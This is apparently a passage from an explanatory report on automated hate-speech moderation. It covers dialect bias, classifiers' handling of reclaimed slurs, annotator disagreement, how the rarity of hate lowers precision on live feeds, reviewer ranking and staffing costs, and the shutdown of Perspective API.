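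All of these are trained classifiers, and a prompted model may not share their faults, but it can still pick up the bias from its user. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect, so some of the bias was already in the labels. If a developer uses tweets labeled without that information as examples in a prompt, the prompt passes the annotators' mistakes on to the model. If the developer uses them as a test set, the model's measured recall falls when it correctly passes a harmless tweet that annotators labeled offensive. A more direct check is to write the same harmless messages in both dialects and count how often the model's label changes.

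### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them and use them among themselves with affection or pride. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether models can tell this use from abuse. They used 300 posts, nearly half from Twitter, with 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the targeted community had judged each post, assuming its author also belonged to that community. The majority judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses and the rest derogatory.

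Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models and four moderation models, paired by family. The researchers used a short prompt that only named the two labels, and a longer one that also defined them and said that the author was a member of the group. ShieldGemma takes a written policy instead, so they added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate it. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard give a fixed kind of verdict whatever the prompt, and the researchers counted "unsafe" or "harmful" as "derogatory".

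| General-purpose model | F1 with definitions | Moderation model | F1 with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | rose | Omni-Moderation | rose |
| Gemma 2 | rose | ShieldGemma | rose |
| Llama 3 | fell | LlamaGuard 3 | not adjustable |
| WildChat | fell | WildGuard | not adjustable |

Agreement with the community's majority was poor. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models did best on the b-word. On the n-word, every kappa was negative except Llama 3's, which was 0.04. WildGuard, which was designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post, so it evidently treats any post with a slur as harmful.

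Overall, the moderation models did no better than the general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and the other two pairs were close. Whether a platform removes a reclaimed slur may therefore depend on which company's model it uses.

The comparison with the annotators is not quite fair to the models under the short prompt, because the annotators knew that the author belonged to the group and the models were not told this. A model that called a post derogatory might have been making a sensible guess without that information. The longer prompt added both the definitions and the author's identity, so some of the improvement may have come from the identity rather than the definitions.

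### Would a better policy fix it?

A platform could argue that the prompt caused the false alarms, and that a policy with a clear exception for reclaimed slurs would stop them. The audit offers some support for this. Definitions raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four of the six systems that could use them. When definitions changed one of Gemma 2's labels, the new label was more often right than wrong for all three slurs. The success with quoted hate is also encouraging.

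But a high F1 is easy to get here because "reclaimed" is both the class to be detected and the more common one. A program that answered "reclaimed" for every post would have an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 with its amended policy, which is still lower. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with definitions, were more accurate than this program.

ShieldGemma's results also show that F1 can rise without the model understanding the posts any better. The new statement lowered ShieldGemma's estimated probability that a post broke the policy by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The model became more lenient towards both kinds of post, which raised its F1 because it had been flagging too much. A platform that made the same change would also let more real abuse through.

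Llama 3 and WildChat became less accurate with the same definitions, and most of the labels they changed had been correct. The models' explanations changed more than their decisions. With definitions, they repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", and "reclamatory" became one of the most typical words in their reasons for calling a post derogatory. Without definitions, they more often pointed to something in the post, such as an emoji or a hashtag. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations repeated wording from the prompt.

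Chance and Chang conclude that supplying any definitions causes the trouble, however they are worded. That goes further than their evidence, since they tried only one set of definitions, gave the models no labelled examples, and used general-purpose models that are now old. A stronger model with better instructions might do much better. Wang and Song's results suggest that reclaimed slurs still cause false alarms in models from September 2026, though they did not try to write a prompt for such slurs.

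The stronger argument against relying on prompt wording is that the tweet may not contain the information needed to judge it. When somebody quotes hate to condemn it, the condemnation is usually in the text, and a prompt can tell the model to look for it. But whether the n-word is offensive as a greeting between friends depends on who is speaking to whom. A policy that protects members of the group doesn't help if the model has no information about who they are. A program could pass along the author's profile or earlier tweets, but the platform would then be guessing people's race or sexuality to judge their language, and it would sometimes guess wrong.

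Chance and Chang recommend sending such posts to human reviewers and giving the communities concerned a say in the policy. That would be slower and wouldn't produce a single right answer, because the annotators in their data, all members of those communities, often disagreed.

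## From a test set to a live feed

A test score describes how a classifier did on one set of tweets with one set of labels. On a live feed, hateful tweets are rare, and people disagree about many of them. The disagreement makes the score uncertain, but the rarity is a bigger problem, because a classifier that does extremely well in testing can be wrong about nearly every tweet it flags there.

### How far people agree on hate

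Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, drew 240,000 tweets at random from one day in September 2022 and had three people label each one as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, and two of the three on another 6.4%. These rates overstate how well people agree on the harder cases, because most tweets are plainly neutral and easy to agree on. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, labelled a larger sample from the same day and report a Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for three or more annotators, of only 0.50.

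High raw agreement and a middling kappa can go together. With the *HateDay* figures, any two annotators agree on about 95.5% of tweets. If chance alone would produce 91%, because everybody answers "neutral" most of the time, then

kappa = (0.955 − 0.91) / (1 − 0.91) = 0.50

In the 2026 study, kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish, with English at 0.42.

A majority vote hides most of this dissent. It labels a tweet hateful whether two or all three annotators call it hateful, and not hateful whether one or none of them does. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, the first author also checked every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful and corrected the label where necessary. In one analysis, they grouped 423 hateful tweets by the original votes.

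| Annotators who had called the tweet hateful | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| one of three | 169 | 40% |
| two of three | 151 | 36% |
| all three | 103 | 24% |

A majority vote would have labeled the 169 tweets in the first row as not hateful. Based on the votes in the table, the average annotator flagged (169 + 2 × 151 + 3 × 103) / (3 × 423), or 61%, of the tweets that the study counts as hateful. A classifier with a recall of 0.61 would therefore find about as many of them as one trained annotator.

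Some of the missing votes were probably lapses of attention, since an annotator can read hundreds of tweets without seeing a hateful one. The researchers planted four known items in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if the annotator missed them. Other votes are missing because the annotator had real doubts about the tweet, and such tweets are hard for classifiers too. In *HateDay*, tweets that the annotators disagreed on made up a larger share of the hateful tweets the best models missed than of all hateful tweets.

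Annotators in both studies had to apply a written policy, whatever their own opinion. When researchers ask for people's own views, the labels also depend on who is answering. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* cites a 2024 study in which people with a strong tendency to put themselves down labelled significantly more messages as harmful. Even with detailed guidelines, agreement stayed low in work on German hate speech cited in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*

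Researchers can preserve disagreement among annotators by storing the share of votes as the label. A tweet that two of three annotators marked as hateful then has a label of 0.67, so a predicted probability of 0.6 is close to correct, while 0.99 is overconfident.

### Telling the model whose view to take

If people from different groups judge a tweet differently, a prompt could ask the model to judge as one group would. Masud and colleagues, who showed that an invented vote count can sway a model, also tested this idea. They used 1,580 English posts that had been labelled by people in each of five countries (the United States, Australia, Britain, South Africa and Singapore), and added a sentence to the prompt saying which country the statement was made in.

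Naming the post's country in the prompt moved the labels of the open model Flan-T5-XXL closer to the annotators' labels in all five countries. GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested on 500 of the posts, agreed more with annotators in the United States, Britain and Australia than with those in South Africa and Singapore. On posts in Arabic, French, German and Hindi, naming the language raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with the human labels. Platforms usually know a post's language and often its country, so they can easily add these cues. But the cues don't describe the reader whose judgment the model is supposed to match.

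Masud and colleagues tested the effect of the reader's identity more directly with prompts that, for example, told the model to suppose it was a person of a certain ethnicity. Both the persona and its phrasing changed the labels. No combination of model and persona was sensitive to hate against every group, and they advise caution in using a model as a proxy for annotators. A platform can check a persona's accuracy only by collecting labels from real members of the group, which is the work the persona was meant to save.

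Personal profiles have a similar drawback. The abuse detection survey describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt included psychological traits of the person receiving a message. F1, weighted by class size, rose by 1.5% to 4.4%, and the model found more of the messages that vulnerable people considered harmful. But when the traits conflicted with the message, such as a profane message paired with a profile that suggested a calm reader, the label flipped in up to 9% of cases.

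### Models where people disagree

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders across 14 studies. For each text, the researchers compared the labels of two of three human coders, called the text clear if the two agreed and ambiguous if they did not, and checked the model's label against the third coder's. Agreement was much lower on the ambiguous texts, both between model and human and between different models. For most models, small changes to the prompt also changed more of the labels on those texts.

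The paper concludes that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from unclear texts or unclear instructions. This suggests that a moderation team could cheaply find tweets that people would probably disagree about by labeling each tweet with two models, or with two wordings of the prompt, and looking for different labels. This test will miss cases where the models make the same mistake, as when all four models in Wang and Song's study counted abuse of single individuals as hate.

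A model that is uncertain about the same tweets as people is still a poor substitute for a panel of human annotators. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models used as annotators tend to agree with each other more than people do and have biases of their own, which loses the variety in human judgments. Ten replies from one model show how often it answers "hateful", but rerunning it doesn't add the opinion of someone the tweet attacks.

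### The arithmetic of rare hate

Suppose a platform runs a million tweets through a classifier that has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of non-hateful tweets. In the 2026 study, the average prevalence of hate across eight languages was 0.29% of all tweets, so 2,900 of the million would be hateful.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,320 | 49,855 | 52,175 |
| Not flagged | 580 | 947,245 | 947,825 |
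| Total | 2,900 | 997,100 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 52,175 flagged tweets, 2,320 are flagged correctly, a precision of 4.4%. The classifier labels about 95.0% of all the tweets correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would label about 99.7% correctly.

In the English test set of SemEval-2019, 42% of the tweets are hateful. Given a million tweets in that proportion, the same classifier would catch 336,000 hateful ones and raise 29,000 false alarms, a precision of 92%. Its F1 for the hateful class would be 0.86 on the test set and 0.08 on the feed, although the classifier itself has not changed at all. In general,

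precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, p is prevalence and f is the share of harmless tweets that the classifier flags. To reach a precision of 50% at this prevalence and recall, f would have to fall to 0.23%, or one false alarm for every 430 harmless tweets. For a precision of 90% it would have to be about one in 3,900.

The 5% is only an assumption, and a figure taken from a test set can be too high. Test sets often include many harmless texts that resemble hate, while a random sample of tweets is mostly greetings, football and advertising, which no decent classifier would flag. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only an instruction, caught 42.2% of ToxiGen's hateful texts and flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. At a prevalence of 0.29%, those rates would give a precision of about 5%, but the model would probably flag far fewer than 2.3% of the harmless tweets in a random sample.

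Random sampling at a temperature above 0 also adds false alarms. If it changed the labels of only 1% of the harmless tweets, those false alarms alone would outnumber the hateful tweets by more than three to one.

Prevalence also depends on the policy. *HateDay* reports that an average of 0.7% of tweets from the same day were hateful. It counts attacks on political groups, such as a tweet calling Greens vermin, while the 2026 study follows Twitter's policy, which did not protect people based on their politics. Twitter's narrower definition probably explains most of the difference.

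### A day of Twitter

Only a random sample of real tweets can show how well a classifier handles this. The 2026 study sampled 540,000 tweets, 45,000 for each of eight languages and four countries where people mostly tweet in English. The researchers drew two thirds of each group uniformly at random and the rest with a higher probability for tweets that got more likes, replies and shares in their first ten minutes. Three native speakers labelled each tweet.

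Extrapolating the labels to all tweets in the eight languages gives an estimate of about 225,000 hateful tweets that day. Someone reading 200 tweets a day in the order they were posted would see a hateful one roughly every two days. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted about 9% of them, and either the platform or the users had deleted the other missing tweets. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tweets and accounts, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams and adult content were much more likely to. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were no more likely to disappear than those that only one had, so doubt about the labels doesn't explain the lack of enforcement.

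Tonneau and colleagues then tested how well software could have detected the hateful tweets. For each language, they evaluated Perspective and up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers trained on labelled posts. They used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest. It is the mean of the precision at each hateful tweet, counting down from the highest score. If the hateful tweets are in positions 1, 4 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and average precision is 0.60. A random order would give a value close to the prevalence.

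The table covers the random sample of 30,000 tweets for each language. Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity, was the best of the trained models in all eight languages.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Prevalence | Average precision of the best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
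| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 |

The English score of 0.11 is almost 60 times what a random order would give, but it is far too low for a system that acts without supervision. Perspective doesn't support Turkish, which explains the worst result. With only 32 to 181 hateful tweets per language, the smaller differences mean little.

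GPT-5.1 received a zero-shot prompt with a definition of hate speech, five typical forms of it and a warning that merely offensive, political or profane posts do not count. It had to label each tweet 1 or 0, and did so once per tweet at a temperature of 1.0. The study plots precision and recall for each language but does not list the numbers. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision, and no trained model reached high precision and high recall at the same cut-off. The prompt may have lowered GPT-5.1's precision because it counted subtle negativity towards a group as hate, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence.

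Trained models had looked much better on earlier test sets. In *HateDay*, average precision across models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing hate speech datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Results on the random tweets were better when the groups covered by a language's datasets more closely matched the groups that people actually attacked in that language. More labelled data was not associated with better results.

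A platform can run a small version of this test on its own feed, but recall is much harder to measure than precision. In the million-tweet example, labelling 500 flagged tweets would find about 22 hateful ones, enough for a rough estimate of precision. The missed hateful tweets make up only about one in 1,600 of the nearly 950,000 unflagged tweets, so labelling 10,000 of those would find about six.

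### Sorting tweets for reviewers

Trained models gave about half of the hateful tweets scores in the top 3.2%. In the million-tweet example, the top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, of which 1,450 would be hateful. That is a precision of 4.5%, about the same as that of the classifier in the table above.

The consequences of that precision depend on what the platform does with the flagged tweets. Deleting them all would remove 30,550 harmless tweets, 21 for each hateful one. If reviewers check them first, the harmless tweets stay up and the false alarms only take up reading time. Reviewers would find one hateful tweet in every 22 they read, compared with one in every 345 if they picked tweets at random.

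People still have to read a lot of tweets. In *HateDay*, reviewing the top 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least the top 10%, which for English meant 5.1 million tweets a day. A moderator who reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours gets through 800, so reading each tweet once would take nearly 6,400 moderators.

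Tonneau and colleagues reduce the load by ranking tweets by how many people are likely to see them as well as by how hateful they look:

ranking score = hatefulness score × log(1 + early engagement)

Early engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had none, and the top 11% received 80% of all engagement with hate. Reviewers can therefore prevent most of the exposure by reading a small share of the tweets. The researchers assumed that three people review each tweet, each reading 100 an hour.

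| Goal across the eight languages | Moderators | Annual cost, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Review 80% of all hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% |

The first cost was 2.9% in an earlier version of the paper. The newer figure falls between the maximum fines under the European Union's Digital Services Act (6% of global turnover) and Britain's Online Safety Act (10%). Neither law covers all eight languages, and moderating English alone would cost 1.3%. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, the total falls to 2.6%. In the six languages with published staff numbers, the moderators Twitter reported in 2023 could have prevented about 24.5% of the engagement, on average.

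These estimates are optimistic in assuming that reviewers act on every hateful tweet they read. The study's own annotators did not recognise all of them. If three reviewers voted as the annotators did and decided by majority, they would clear the 40% of hateful tweets that only one annotator marked as hateful. The formula also gives a score of zero to any tweet without early engagement, however violent, so a threat that nobody has liked or answered goes to the bottom of the queue, even though the person it addresses may have read it. A platform would need a separate queue for threats.

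### Why a bare yes or no cannot rank

GPT-5.1 labels each tweet 1 or 0, which doesn't rank the tweets within either group. If the platform in the example has time to review only 10,000 of its 52,175 flagged tweets, it has to pick them at random, and it will find about 445 hateful ones. With a score for each tweet, it could start with those most likely to be hateful. If it later hires more reviewers, they can find the 580 hateful tweets that the model missed only by searching all the unflagged ones. With a trained classifier, the platform could raise or lower the cut-off to match the number of reviewers.

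A program can get a score from a prompted model as well as a label. The best score is usually the probability of the label's token, if the provider returns it. According to Chance and Chang, ShieldGemma outputs the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a post breaks the policy. Ranking posts requires only the order of these probabilities, so the ranking can still be useful if fewer than 90% of the posts scored 0.9 break the policy.

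The model can also write a confidence score. The prompts in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) ask for a confidence from 0% to 100% with each tweet's offensive label and hate label. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's written probabilities mostly avoided the middle of the scale, and scores that bunch together leave many ties. The share of "hateful" answers over repeated runs can also serve as a score, but it is coarse, since ten runs allow only eleven different values and cost ten times as much as one.

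A prompted model that outputs a score may still rank tweets poorly. In *HateDay*, the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B reached an average precision of 4.6% and 3.5% on random English tweets, against 10.1% for Perspective. On French tweets they reached 7.3% and 5.3%, against 37.7%. Both were small models from 2024, tested with a single prompt. The 2026 study used GPT-5.1 only for yes-or-no labels, so it did not test whether a large model's probabilities would rank tweets better than Perspective's scores.

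Using the two kinds of model together also costs less than running a large language model on every tweet. According to the abuse detection survey, checking every post that way is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so platforms tend to use large language models only for posts that a smaller model can't settle. In the example, a language model could check the top 32,000 tweets selected by a trained model. If the language model had a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% on those tweets, precision would rise from 4.5% to 43%.

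The 5% figure is too optimistic, because the harmless tweets that reach the language model are those that look most like hate. In the 2026 study, offensive tweets that attacked no protected group made up 38% of the top 0.5%, and many others quoted hate or depended on context. If the language model flagged two in five of the harmless tweets in the slice, as GPT-4o did with the borderline Spanish tweets about protests, precision would be only about 9%. The model could still help by putting the slice in a better order for reviewers.

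### The end of Perspective

Perspective API, the model that ranked best in all eight languages, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to something else. Chance and Chang write that platforms are turning to language models instead, with the policy written into the prompt. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, people who asked what would replace its Perspective plug-in, including one who had no other tool for toxic posts, were advised to use its general AI tools.

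Perspective had two faults that a prompted model can avoid. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) points out that it judged each text without context, while a prompt can include the tweet being answered. Perspective's developers also retrained it without version numbers or a list of changes. Retraining can raise the scores of the same tweets, so a platform with a set cut-off might suddenly have twice as many tweets to review without knowing why. Using a fixed, dated release of a language model avoids this.

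A platform that replaces Perspective with a prompt that returns only HOF or NOT would lose the ranking that made Perspective useful to reviewers. It can still compare the two on its own posts until the end of December. It can score a large random sample with Perspective and with a language model's token probabilities, have people label the few hundred posts each ranks highest, and count how many are hateful. The labelling takes at most a few days, and the comparison tests both systems at the prevalence of hateful posts they will face in use.
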